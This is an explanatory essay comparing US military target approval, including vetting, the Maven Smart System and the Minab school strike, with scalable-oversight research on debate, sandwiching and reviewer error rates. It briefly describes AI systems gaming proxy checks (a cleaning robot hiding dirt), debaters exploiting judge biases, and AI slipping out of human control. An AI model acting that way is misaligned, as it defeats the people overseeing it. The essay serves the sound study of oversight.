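# Military target approval and the problem of overseeing AI outputs that people cannot verify

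## How a military target is approved and what scalable oversight means

Target approval is the process by which armed forces decide whether they may attack a particular place, object or person. It starts with a target nomination, which is a proposal to attack and the intelligence offered to justify it. Reviewers check the nomination, and then an approver accepts or rejects it. In the US military, much of this work now runs through decision-support systems, which gather intelligence and propose or rank targets but leave the decision to a person. These systems combine satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and written reports into one record or score, known as fused data. An approver often has neither the time nor the access to trace it back to its sources.

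Since 2016, AI researchers have studied a similar problem under the name scalable oversight, which refers to methods that let a weaker or less informed judge supervise a more capable system. Their examples come from software, exam questions and long documents rather than air strikes, but in both fields someone is accountable for an output they cannot fully check. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is a well-known military example.

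### From a suspicion to a target folder

In an invented example, analysts suspect that an armed group keeps rockets in a walled compound at the edge of a town. Satellite images show trucks arriving at night. In an intercepted phone call, two men talk about "the store". A military database entry from several years ago lists the site as weapons storage. Four family houses stand just outside the wall.

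The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out general US targeting doctrine in *Joint Publication 3-60* (JP 3-60, 2018). It describes a cycle of six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the damage after a strike. Their *Target Development Standards* (2016) gives more detailed rules for the early phases. Commands may tailor some of the steps, and the Joint Chiefs revise both documents from time to time, so practice in a given war can differ from the text.

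The first stage is target development. Any command, service or agency can put the compound forward, and analysts then open an electronic target folder for it. The folder is a set of linked web pages that holds the intelligence, planning and legal information on one target. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* gives a similar example, in which the folder holds the evidence that a building is an insurgent group's weapons cache and not a general store full of civilian shoppers. Analysts record where the compound is, what it looks like, what it does for the armed group, why that matters to the group's wider supply system, and what they expect to happen if the group loses it. They must cite their sources.

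Much of this information comes from existing records. For a fixed site, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts to take the code for the site's function from the existing military database and to check that the existing description is current and accurate. The old entry on the compound therefore passes into the new folder unless somebody notices that it is out of date. The rules for keeping information current are loose in peacetime. Staff must revalidate target graphics every five years, or as quickly as possible in a crisis, and should review the target lists of standing war plans at least every three years. Each command also sets its own limit on how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be. A target that passes that limit can come off the list, and it should then go through the later checks again before it returns.

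When the folder is complete enough, reviewers who did not write it check that it meets the standards. The compound is now a "candidate target".

### Vetting and validation

Vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a nomination is accurate. The command routinely sends its request to four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (which handles intercepted communications) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles imagery). Under the 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff standards, they examine nine elements of the folder, including the target's identity, location, function, significance and sourcing. Each agency then votes to concur, concur with comments, "nonconcur" with reasons, or abstain because it has no expertise or no intelligence on the target. If an agency does not reply, the command must not record this as an abstention. Staff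 must tell the commander, or whoever holds the authority to validate, that the agency did not vote.

Each agency votes on whether the description is accurate within its own intelligence discipline, not on whether attacking the place is a good idea. For the compound, the imagery agency can confirm the coordinates, the buildings and the trucks, but trucks at night are consistent with either a weapons store or a wholesale grocer. The phone call is also ambiguous. Two votes to concur would therefore mean that two bodies of reporting are consistent with the recorded function, which is much weaker evidence than two sightings of rockets.

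The agencies normally have ten working days to vet a batch of about twenty candidate targets. A command that can show an operational need may ask for expedited vetting, which gives the agencies at most 48 hours.

In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed commanders to skip vetting but advised against it, because skipping it could significantly raise the operational risk. In 2018 they described vetting as an optional step for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have both civilian and military uses. They reasoned that if every target went to the agencies, the risky ones would get too little attention. This is a sensible way to ration experts, but it assumes that someone can tell the risky targets from the safe ones beforehand. A compound listed in a database as "weapons storage" looks safe, but the entry may be wrong, and vetting is meant to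 find such errors. The vetting votes are also not binding under the 2018 doctrine. They clarify risk and uncertainty for the commander, who keeps full authority to strike.

The next step, validation, determines whether the target is lawful and serves the commander's aims. The joint force commander, who leads the forces of several services in an operation, is responsible for validation and may delegate it to a general or admiral. A legal adviser makes a recommendation on the law of war and on any restrictions the rules of engagement require. If the compound passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list with conditions such as a ban on cluster munitions. If it fails, it comes off the lists for that plan and may move to the no-strike list, which covers hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places. A protected place can become a lawful target, for example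 if a force turns a school into a barracks, so the adviser needs to know how people are using a building now as well as what it was built for.

Validation also happens twice, once to make a target available for planning and again before engagement, because the surroundings change.

### The duty to verify

The central legal rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are military objectives and not civilians, civilian objects or under special protection. They must also call off or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under Article 52, a place normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, counts as civilian unless there is enough reason to think otherwise.

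The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Its Law of War Manual nevertheless requires feasible precautions to verify targets. Since a 2023 revision of the manual, decision-makers have also had to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military objectives.

The duty in Article 57 falls on both planners and deciders, so an approver does not discharge it merely by pointing out that analysts did the work. The article requires what is feasible, which states commonly read as whatever is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time. It sets no error rate or minimum number of sources. Whether an approver who reads a fused record has done "everything feasible" depends on what further checks were possible, such as another drone pass over the compound, a question to the analyst about the age of the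 database entry, or a day's delay. A tool that makes checking faster arguably raises the standard because more checks become practicable. But if commanders use the time saved to make more decisions, they may have no more time to check each one.

### The estimate of civilian harm and the commander's decision

Staff next work out which weapon would destroy the compound and what else it would do. Trained and certified personnel prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian property from each type of weapon under consideration. Under the 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff standards, if the nearest civilian building lies within a set radius of the target, analysts must record what it is and its distance and direction from the target, so the folder includes the houses outside the wall. In the 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out a decision based solely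 on a "mechanistic or numeric process", and cases above the limits for the region go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

Errors in the earlier steps carry over into the estimate. If families also live inside the wall but the folder describes only a weapons store, the estimate may be far too low, even if staff carefully count the residents of the four houses.

Finally, the compound joins a draft list of prioritised targets, and the commander approves or refuses it. Target folders are long, so staff prepare briefs that summarise them and present the weapon options and damage estimate. Intelligence agencies should have another chance to raise concerns at this stage, especially if much time has passed since validation. So even without AI, the approver decides from a summary of other people's work and has to trust that the interpreters, image analysts and database clerks who contributed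 to it were right.

This process is called deliberate targeting, and it is used for targets that a force knows about in advance. When a target turns up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, the force uses a faster process called dynamic targeting.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main decision-support system for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to fighting units. The system's main contractor is the data company Palantir. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies the system's development in a series of army exercises and describes a digital workflow that runs from the intelligence analyst to the person choosing targets, then to the firing unit, and back to analysts who examine the damage.

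Maven contributes most at the start, when it helps find possible targets and assemble data. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and mark possible targets, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that analysts once spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Language models were added later, and a former technology chief of the programme told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can look for patterns over time across thousands of detections. At the compound, a model might connect a month of truck movements that no single analyst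 had watched.

Commanders can also have the system generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates in the Iran war. It also relayed a Guardian report that the system recommends weapons, taking into account stockpiles and past performance.

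Less public information is available about the middle of the process. Palantir's list of Maven's baseline capabilities, as reproduced by CSIS, includes "target management" and planning but has no separate entry for vetting votes or legal review, though the list is not exhaustive. Still, nothing in these accounts suggests that the software replaces the agencies' votes or the lawyer's recommendation. It carries the request through the chain of command and shows information on civilian populations on the same screen as the target. Once a user has chosen a target, the software compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result from the same interface, and the software can store the damage assessments afterwards.

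An approver sees a map with live feeds and a yellow box around each object that the computer-vision models have picked out. The same interface shows the positions of friendly forces and a ranked set of strike options. Probasco notes that the system restricts data and shapes the display according to a user's role and clearance. This is good security practice, but it means an approver may be unable to open an item that an analyst relied on. For the compound, the approver might see a box around the main building, the label "weapons storage" and three strike options. The age of the database entry could be several clicks away, or on a page the approver has no permission to open.

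Some of the more detailed descriptions of such a screen are hypothetical. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a ranked target list that shows a confidence level, sourcing and an estimate of civilian harm for every entry. They offer it as an illustration of what an AI system of this kind could do, not as a description of Maven.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is mostly about speed and staffing. Probasco reports that with Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. An unnamed official told Manson that language models add a fivefold gain in speed to the tenfold gain from computer vision. None of these figures measures how many targets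 were wrong. A small cell may be just as accurate as a large one, and clerical mistakes probably fall when nobody has to copy coordinates between systems by hand. But the larger staff also included many people who might have happened to know that the compound had changed hands.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a senior Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after a war with Iran in which Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that from October 1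 the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands its licence covers. Most users do not approve targets. The platform also handles troop records, logistics and supplies, and the user figures do not show how many accounts belong to approvers.

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover systems that analyse intelligence or recommend targets. They trace this gap to an assumption that a person who makes the final decision is thereby exercising judgment, and object that the software has already shaped the choice by then. The law of war and targeting doctrine apply to a strike whatever tools the staff used, but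 there is no rule written for the software itself, such as one on how reliable its recommendations must be or how an approver should test them. Among other remedies, they ask the Pentagon to invest in scalable oversight.

### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, introduced the term "scalable oversight" and listed it among five practical research problems. The problem is how to get a system to behave well when people can evaluate its work properly only occasionally. Suppose a robot cleans an office, and the true measure of its work is how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the result for several hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the developers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained on those checks may learn to hide the dirt.

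In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis from the cost of supervision to the supervisor's ability. They described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills relevant to a task. A person supervising such a system might inspect an answer for hours and still not know whether it is right.

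They also worked on a way to study the problem before such systems exist, which Ajeya Cotra had earlier named "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get correct answers out of the model without expert help. The researchers wait until the end to compare the results with the ground truth, the fact that settles whether an output was right. The method therefore requires questions whose answers someone else already knows. In a first experiment, participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering specialist exam questions and questions about texts too long to read in the time allowed. They did better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided.

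Target approval involves both versions of the oversight problem. With another week, an approver could in principle check more of the compound's folder. This is the 2016 problem, in which thorough checking takes too much time or money. But more time would not help the same person understand an intercepted call in an unfamiliar dialect, which is closer to the 2022 problem, in which the overseer lacks the ability to check.

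Alignment researchers have proposed several ways for a judge (the person or model that decides whether an output is right) to do better than simply trusting or distrusting the system.

Decomposition splits a question the judge cannot answer into smaller ones the judge can. To decide whether the compound is a lawful target, the approver would ask when someone last confirmed its function, who lives inside the wall, and what the trucks could be carrying besides rockets.

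In adversarial critique, a second system looks for faults in the first one's output. In the version called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before the judge. For the compound, one system would defend the label "weapons storage" and the other would argue that the building is a wholesale grocer.

Spot-checking means closely examining a random sample of outputs to draw conclusions about the rest. A separate team would investigate a few dozen nominations from scratch, perhaps including the compound, and use the error rate in that sample to estimate how many of the others were wrong.

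## Where the target approver's problem matches the alignment problem and where it differs

A judge may be unable to verify an output because they lack access to the evidence, time to read it, or the ability to follow the reasoning. In the compound example, the approver may not have clearance for the intercepted call, or may have clearance but only two minutes to read an eighty-page folder. The approver may also read everything and still be unable to tell whether a month of truck movements supports the label "weapons storage".

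One way to tell these apart in a given case is to ask whether the approver could check the label if given every source document. If the approver could do so within the available time, the problem was access. If it would take a free week, the approver was also short of time. If the approver still could not check the label after that week, the approver lacks understanding. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software that AI models build, defend and test, lists competence, time and information among its conditions for effective human review. Its measure of competence is the share of planted faults that reviewers catch unaided. For time, it compares the median review time with the time allowed, and for information, it counts the decision records with missing fields. A command could collect the same figures on its approvers.

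### Target approval mostly lacks access and time

In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, the international lawyers Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) describe interfaces that make it hard to see where data came from or how good it is, and a pace that leaves less time for cross-checking. They connect both problems to the strike in Minab. Intelligence staff had reportedly known for years that the database was out of date. Understanding that a building has become a school takes no special expertise, but somebody has to see a recent record of it and have time to look.

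Some AI safety researchers themselves cite military targeting. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders could detect AI systems that have slipped out of human control. It uses AI-assisted targeting to show how oversight can fail while a person is still formally in charge. In the cases it cites, officers approved outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. The paper blames speed, lack of access to the underlying data, and institutions that reward speed over verification. The officers also did not understand the system's classification logic, but twenty seconds would have been too short to examine even simple logic.

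Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that deep-learning systems produce scores without a legible chain of inference, so approvers are "ratifying a recommendation whose premises they cannot inspect". Approvers can't inspect the model's reasoning, but they mainly need to know whether its label is correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the term "verifiability without transparency" for cases where a user checks a claim's consequences or supporting evidence without seeing inside the model. For example, a clear photograph of rockets in the main building would confirm the label "weapons storage" however the software arrived at it.

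The argument from opacity is stronger when the score is most of the evidence. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks individuals by their inferred likelihood of posing a threat. An approver who has little information besides a person's rank may have nothing to check except the reasoning that produced that rank.

When an approver doesn't understand something, someone else usually does. For example, a linguist can translate a call that the approver can't follow. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent authority whose reasoning citizens could not follow, and concludes that better institutions would not be enough to make its power legitimate. No publicly described target nomination has involved reasoning nearly that far beyond human understanding.

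### Alignment theory mostly assumes a lack of understanding

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the case Rost worries about, in which an answer contains a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be flawed too, and so on. The paper proposes that two systems argue until they reach a point simple enough for a human judge to decide.

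They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need. They replaced the human judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can decide only the relatively easy problems in the class P. If one system supplies a supporting statement x, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) true. This covers the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with evidence that is easy to check even if it is hard to find. If an opponent may reply with y, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Complexity theorists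 generally believe this class is far larger than P.

Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of her counts for the halves is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge only has to check some sums and test whether one number is prime.

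This judge lacks only computing power, because everyone has the original question and the judge can carry out the last step. An argument about the compound instead comes down to what is inside it, which the approver cannot compute however many times the debaters halve the dispute. Irving and colleagues recognised this limit, writing that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

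Later theory has largely kept this view of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, cut the computation an honest debater needs from an exponential to a polynomial number of steps. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives each participant a capability score and assumes that the judge scores lower than at least one adviser. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that this literature treats the AI's advantage as "largely computational". They think the advantage is more likely to come from facts about the world that the AI has learned and people have not. That is closer to the approver's situation, although the approver lacks access to a specific piece of evidence, such as a photograph, rather than knowledge of a general pattern.

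The experiments match the target approver's problem better than the theory does. Researchers in 2018 had no systems that reasoned better than people across many subjects, so Irving and colleagues suggested hiding information from the judge as a substitute for a gap in reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds of gap. In some tasks the judge could not see an article that the debaters had read, and in others there was no article and the gap was in skill. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports clearer benefits from debate when there was a hidden text than when there was not.

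### Which remedies carry over

An approver who lacks access to the relevant evidence needs someone to open the file, show the date of the database entry or send another drone. Two models that have read the same outdated entry can debate it at length without discovering that the compound has changed hands. Debate can help this approver only if one side has evidence the approver has not seen and can show it in a form the approver can trust.

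Alignment methods can help more when the approver has time. A critic that finds the one doubtful page in a folder may save the approver hours, and several reviewers can divide up a long list of claims. Delaying the strike also helps and requires no research.

Fixing one problem can make another worse. If a command gave every approver access to all 179 of Maven's data sources but still allowed two minutes per target, approvers would not have enough time to use that access. Extra time, even a week, would not help an approver who still could not open the file.

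### How the two positions compare

In both fields, there is usually a fact that would settle the question. Zhang and colleagues limit their model to statements with a definite truth value, and "there were rockets in this building on Tuesday" is one. Anyone who went inside could check it without being smarter than the software, although an approver can rarely send anyone in and the strike may destroy the evidence. Alignment researchers cannot count on such a check existing. If a superhuman system drew up a fifty-year economic plan, there might be no comparable way to verify it. Part of the approver's decision is also a judgment rather than a question of fact. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and well-informed lawyers can disagree about what is excessive. Alignment has a similar difficulty. Irving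 and colleagues accept that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt it on complex moral questions.

The two fields differ more on whether the system is trained to persuade. Debate trains systems to win the judge's verdict, so they may learn to exploit the judge's biases, a danger Carro and colleagues call "judge hacking". A computer-vision model that draws a yellow box around a truck has been trained to match labelled images, not to win anyone's approval. In targeting, persuasion is more likely to come from people, such as an analyst who has spent months on the compound. Language models are a partial exception. Shoker and Dorsey point out in *Testing the Limits* that developers optimise many of them for user engagement, which can encourage people to defer to their answers.

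The verdict also has a different purpose. For Irving and colleagues, alignment is "a training-time problem". The judge's verdicts teach a system that lying loses debates, and after training the system can answer without a debate. An approver's verdict releases one strike. Zhang and colleagues write that after deployment, a person usually decides whether to accept a single model's answer. They compare this to consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong. Evidence that debate is a good way to train honest models would therefore not show that it helps an approver make the right decision about a particular strike.

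Training cannot always tolerate more mistakes by the judge, even if no single verdict matters much. Lechner and colleagues show that in some of their debate problems, a learner with a perfect judge makes at most d mistakes, but if the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer except in k rounds, mistakes grow roughly in step with k. This would matter to armed forces that used approvals as training data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that systems trained on the approval of people whose judgment has deteriorated would reinforce the conditions that weaken their oversight. It proposes auditing approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight was. A command that retrained its software on past approvals without such an audit could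 teach it to produce nominations that tired officers accept.

Commanders can call off a strike until late in the process, but they can't undo it. Afterwards they can only investigate, compensate and try to avoid a repeat. After a routine training error, such as a bad batch of labels, a developer can often discard the model and start again. But the worst outcomes that alignment researchers fear are also permanent, and on a much larger scale. Refusing a strike can do permanent harm too, because if the compound does hold rockets, the group may fire them the next morning.

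Evidence is harder to trust in targeting than in alignment, because an enemy has reasons to tamper with it. The armed group could move rockets in grocery trucks, leave decoys in another compound, or talk about "the store" on a line it knows is tapped. In debate theory, the main adversary is the dishonest debater, who chooses what to show. Irving and colleagues require that whatever a debater reveals from the source material "cannot be a lie". An authentic satellite image of a staged scene can meet that condition and still mislead. A language model that summarises intercepted messages also reads text that the enemy wrote, and the enemy may have written it with such a model in mind.

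An approver has an advantage over the judges in many experiments because an approver can decline to decide. Kenton and colleagues, like Carro and colleagues, gave their judges two answers to choose from. An approver can ask for another drone pass or refuse the target, and the legal presumption that a house or school is civilian also favors refusal when the evidence is thin. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a claim fails if the reviewer runs out of rounds before enough checks have passed. However, every extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail through human error. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, but they note that debate would be useless if the winning move were always to say that nobody can know. Likewise, an approver who rejected every nomination would avoid approving strikes on schools but would be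 no use to the commander.

### Sandwiching and the missing experts

Sandwiching, in which experts score how well non-experts supervise a model, lets researchers test an oversight method before they have to rely on it. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) gives the example of people who barely know a language supervising a model's translations from it, which researchers then compare with the work of fluent speakers. The experts take part only at the end because researchers want methods that will still work when no human expert is better than the model.

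In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues used questions that already had answers in place of the experts. One group worked on exam questions, and another worked on questions about long texts. The second group had five minutes per question about a story of about 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
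| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people in each group. Bowman and colleagues removed one participant from each group for doing too well unaided. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody could do in real oversight. Participants learned useful habits, such as asking the model for a quotation and searching the story for it. But their confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent on the exams and from 38 to 75 percent on the stories, even more than their accuracy did. When the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right only 81 percent of the time on the exams and 88 percent on the stories.

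The timed reader is much like a target approver, a capable adult who could answer the question with more time. A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested creating non-experts this way, by giving people who could do a task too little time or withholding relevant facts from them. Armed forces have unintentionally created many such non-experts, but they lack someone who can check whether their answers are right.

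A panel of senior analysts with every raw file and a month to read them would be a better standard of comparison than the agencies that vote in vetting. Each agency judges only what falls within its own discipline, and all of them may be relying on the same old database entry. Comparing the panel's verdicts with ordinary ones would show how much haste and restricted access worsen approvers' decisions. It would not reveal a mistake that runs through all the files. Unlike untimed readers of a story, who have the whole text in front of them, the panel would still be inferring what was inside a building it had never entered.

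There are two ways to get closer to ground truth. The organisers of an exercise could fill some compounds with dummy rockets and others with groceries, then have the normal chain of analysts, software and approvers work on them. The organisers would know what each compound held, but they would not be facing an enemy with years of practice at hiding things. Investigators could also return to old nominations where the truth came out later, perhaps because ground troops reached the site. These would not be a random sample, but they would include real deception and real records that nobody had updated.

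US acquisition rules do not guarantee that anyone will run such a test. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) followed a hypothetical targeting system through the Pentagon's process for buying software. It found no fixed mechanism for checking, before the execution phase begins, that the system technically allows meaningful human oversight. Shoker and Dorsey want tests to cover operators, interfaces, command structure and tempo as well as the model, because a model that does well on a static benchmark may behave very differently when people have seconds to respond to it.

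### The objection that a classifier is only an instrument

A sceptic could accept all this and still reject the analogy on the grounds that a target classifier is an unreliable instrument, like a faulty radar, and not an agent more capable than its supervisor. A rested analyst with a good image can label trucks at least as well as the software. The sensible response would then be to measure the error rate by terrain and type of building, measure it again when conditions change, and display it next to the label. This is ordinary engineering and requires no theory of how to supervise a superior intelligence. Cotra's own criteria support the sceptic here. She preferred large generative models to image classifiers as test cases, and thought most work on self-driving cars would not count, partly because developers train the recognition systems almost entirely on labelled data.

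The objection is largely right for computer vision and old database entries, but weaker for the language models since added to these systems. Shoker and Dorsey write that US forces used such models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Maven now includes xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude, and that Grok generated about 2,000 of roughly 5,000 targets struck in 96 hours. When a model summarises a folder, the summary determines which facts the approver reads first and which are left out. The model can also answer follow-up questions fluently but wrongly. An approver who questions it is in the position of a judge in consultancy, even if the model is not deliberately misleading.

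Scalable oversight can also be useful for systems that aren't superhuman. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people judging the output of an AI system they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", a description that fits a decent classifier as well as a language model.

Language models read far more than any officer could, but a person with access and enough time could usually check their summaries against the original reports. Target approval with these models is therefore still different from the problem that debate theory describes, and the analogy holds for only some parts of a targeting system. The approver needs a reliable error rate, on compounds like this one, for the model that drew the yellow box. When relying on the summary, the approver also needs to know what the model that wrote it left out.

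## How much a human check adds to a machine nomination

Even with a reliable error rate for the software, a commander would not know how many approved targets are wrong, because reviewers remove some of the bad nominations and some of the good ones before approval. Review lowers the share of wrong targets on the list only if it removes a larger fraction of the bad nominations than of the good ones.

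### The arithmetic of review

Let p be the share of nominations that are valid, meaning that the intelligence is right and the target is lawful. Let s be the chance that a reviewer rejects an invalid nomination, and f the chance that the same reviewer rejects a valid one. The error rate among approved targets is then:

(1 − p)(1 − s) / [(1 − p)(1 − s) + p(1 − f)]

The top line is the share of all nominations that are invalid and get through anyway. The bottom line is everything that gets through.

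Suppose a command receives 1,000 nominations, of which 900 are valid and 100 are not (p = 0.9). If the reviewer rejects 5 percent of the valid targets (f = 0.05), 855 of them are approved. If the reviewer also rejects 5 percent of the invalid ones (s = 0.05), 95 of those are approved. Of the 950 approved targets, 10 percent are invalid, the same share as before the review. If the reviewer instead rejects 80 percent of the invalid targets (s = 0.8), only 20 are approved, and the error rate falls to 2.3 percent.

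The odds that an approved target is wrong equal the odds that a nomination was wrong, multiplied by (1 − s)/(1 − f), where s is the share of invalid nominations the reviewer rejects and f is the share of valid ones rejected. When s equals f, the multiplier is 1 and the review has no effect on the error rate. With s at 0.8 and f at 0.05, the multiplier is about 0.21. A check therefore lowers the error rate only if the reviewer rejects invalid nominations more often than valid ones. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, put this more simply at a congressional hearing in September 2026, saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

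A command cannot work out s from the number of rejections alone. Two reviewers might each reject 100 of the 1,000 nominations, but one could have caught every invalid target while the other rejected at random and left 10 percent of the approved targets invalid. To estimate s, the command needs to test reviewers on nominations already known to be valid or invalid. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses planted faults in a similar way to measure reviewers' competence.

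A stricter reviewer can lower the error rate but also rejects more valid targets. If s rises to 0.95 and f to 0.3, the error rate drops to 0.8 percent, but the force loses 270 valid targets instead of 45.

The number of wrong approvals also grows with the number of nominations. GZERO Media (2026) relays Katrina Manson's report that language models raised the number of targets Maven can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. With s at 0.8 and the same error rate, a command that reviewed 5,000 nominations instead of 1,000 would approve 100 wrong targets instead of 20. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that at such volumes even a low margin of error would put thousands of civilian lives at risk.

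### Errors that the reviewer shares with the system

In practice, some invalid nominations are much harder to catch than others, although we have so far given the reviewer the same chance of catching each one. Mistakes are especially hard to catch when the reviewer's own evidence repeats them. If a grocer has taken over the compound since its database entry was written, the software, the analyst and the reviewer all read the same outdated label. This is a correlated error, a mistake that the system and its checker share because they rely on the same evidence. Records can go out of date in this way over a decade or more. According to satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the school in Minab was inside the perimeter of an Iranian naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

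Suppose 60 of the 100 invalid nominations rest on an out-of-date record that the reviewer also sees, and s is 0.05 for those and 0.8 for the other 40. The reviewer approves 57 of the first group and 8 of the second, so 65 of the 920 approved targets, or 7.1 percent, are wrong. Averaged over all the invalid nominations, s is 0.35. A command that tested its reviewers only on faults they could see would measure s as 0.8 and expect an error rate of 2.3 percent.

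Adding a second reviewer does little about this. In the table, both reviewers must approve a target. They have the same s and f, and their mistakes are independent except for the influence of the record they share.

| 1,000 nominations, p = 0.9, f = 0.05 | Invalid targets approved | Valid targets approved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, s = 0.05 | 95 | 855 | 10.0% |
| One reviewer, s = 0.8 | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
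| Two reviewers, s = 0.8 | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
| One reviewer, 60 errors from a shared record | 65 | 855 | 7.1% |
| Two reviewers, 60 errors from a shared record | 56 | 812 | 6.4% |

The second reviewer removes four-fifths of the remaining errors when errors are independent, but about a seventh when most of them come from a shared record. In the latter case, the force still loses another 43 valid targets.

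New evidence would help more. If a drone flew over 30 of the 60 sites and its pictures raised s to 0.8 for those 30, a single reviewer would leave an error rate of 4.7 percent. The figure of 60 is invented, and the benefit of a drone flight depends on the real number. A command could estimate that number by checking, for each known mistake, whether any material available to the reviewer would have exposed it.

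Correlated error is easy to confuse with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Training or more time may help a reviewer with automation bias, because contrary evidence is available. The reviewer with the old database entry has none, and may only become more confident after reading the folder more carefully.

### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

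The published accuracy figures for Maven are old, and none of them is a value of p. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cited a Defense One report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's later history of the project, special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it. The models were later helpful at times, but more than half of their detections were still wrong.

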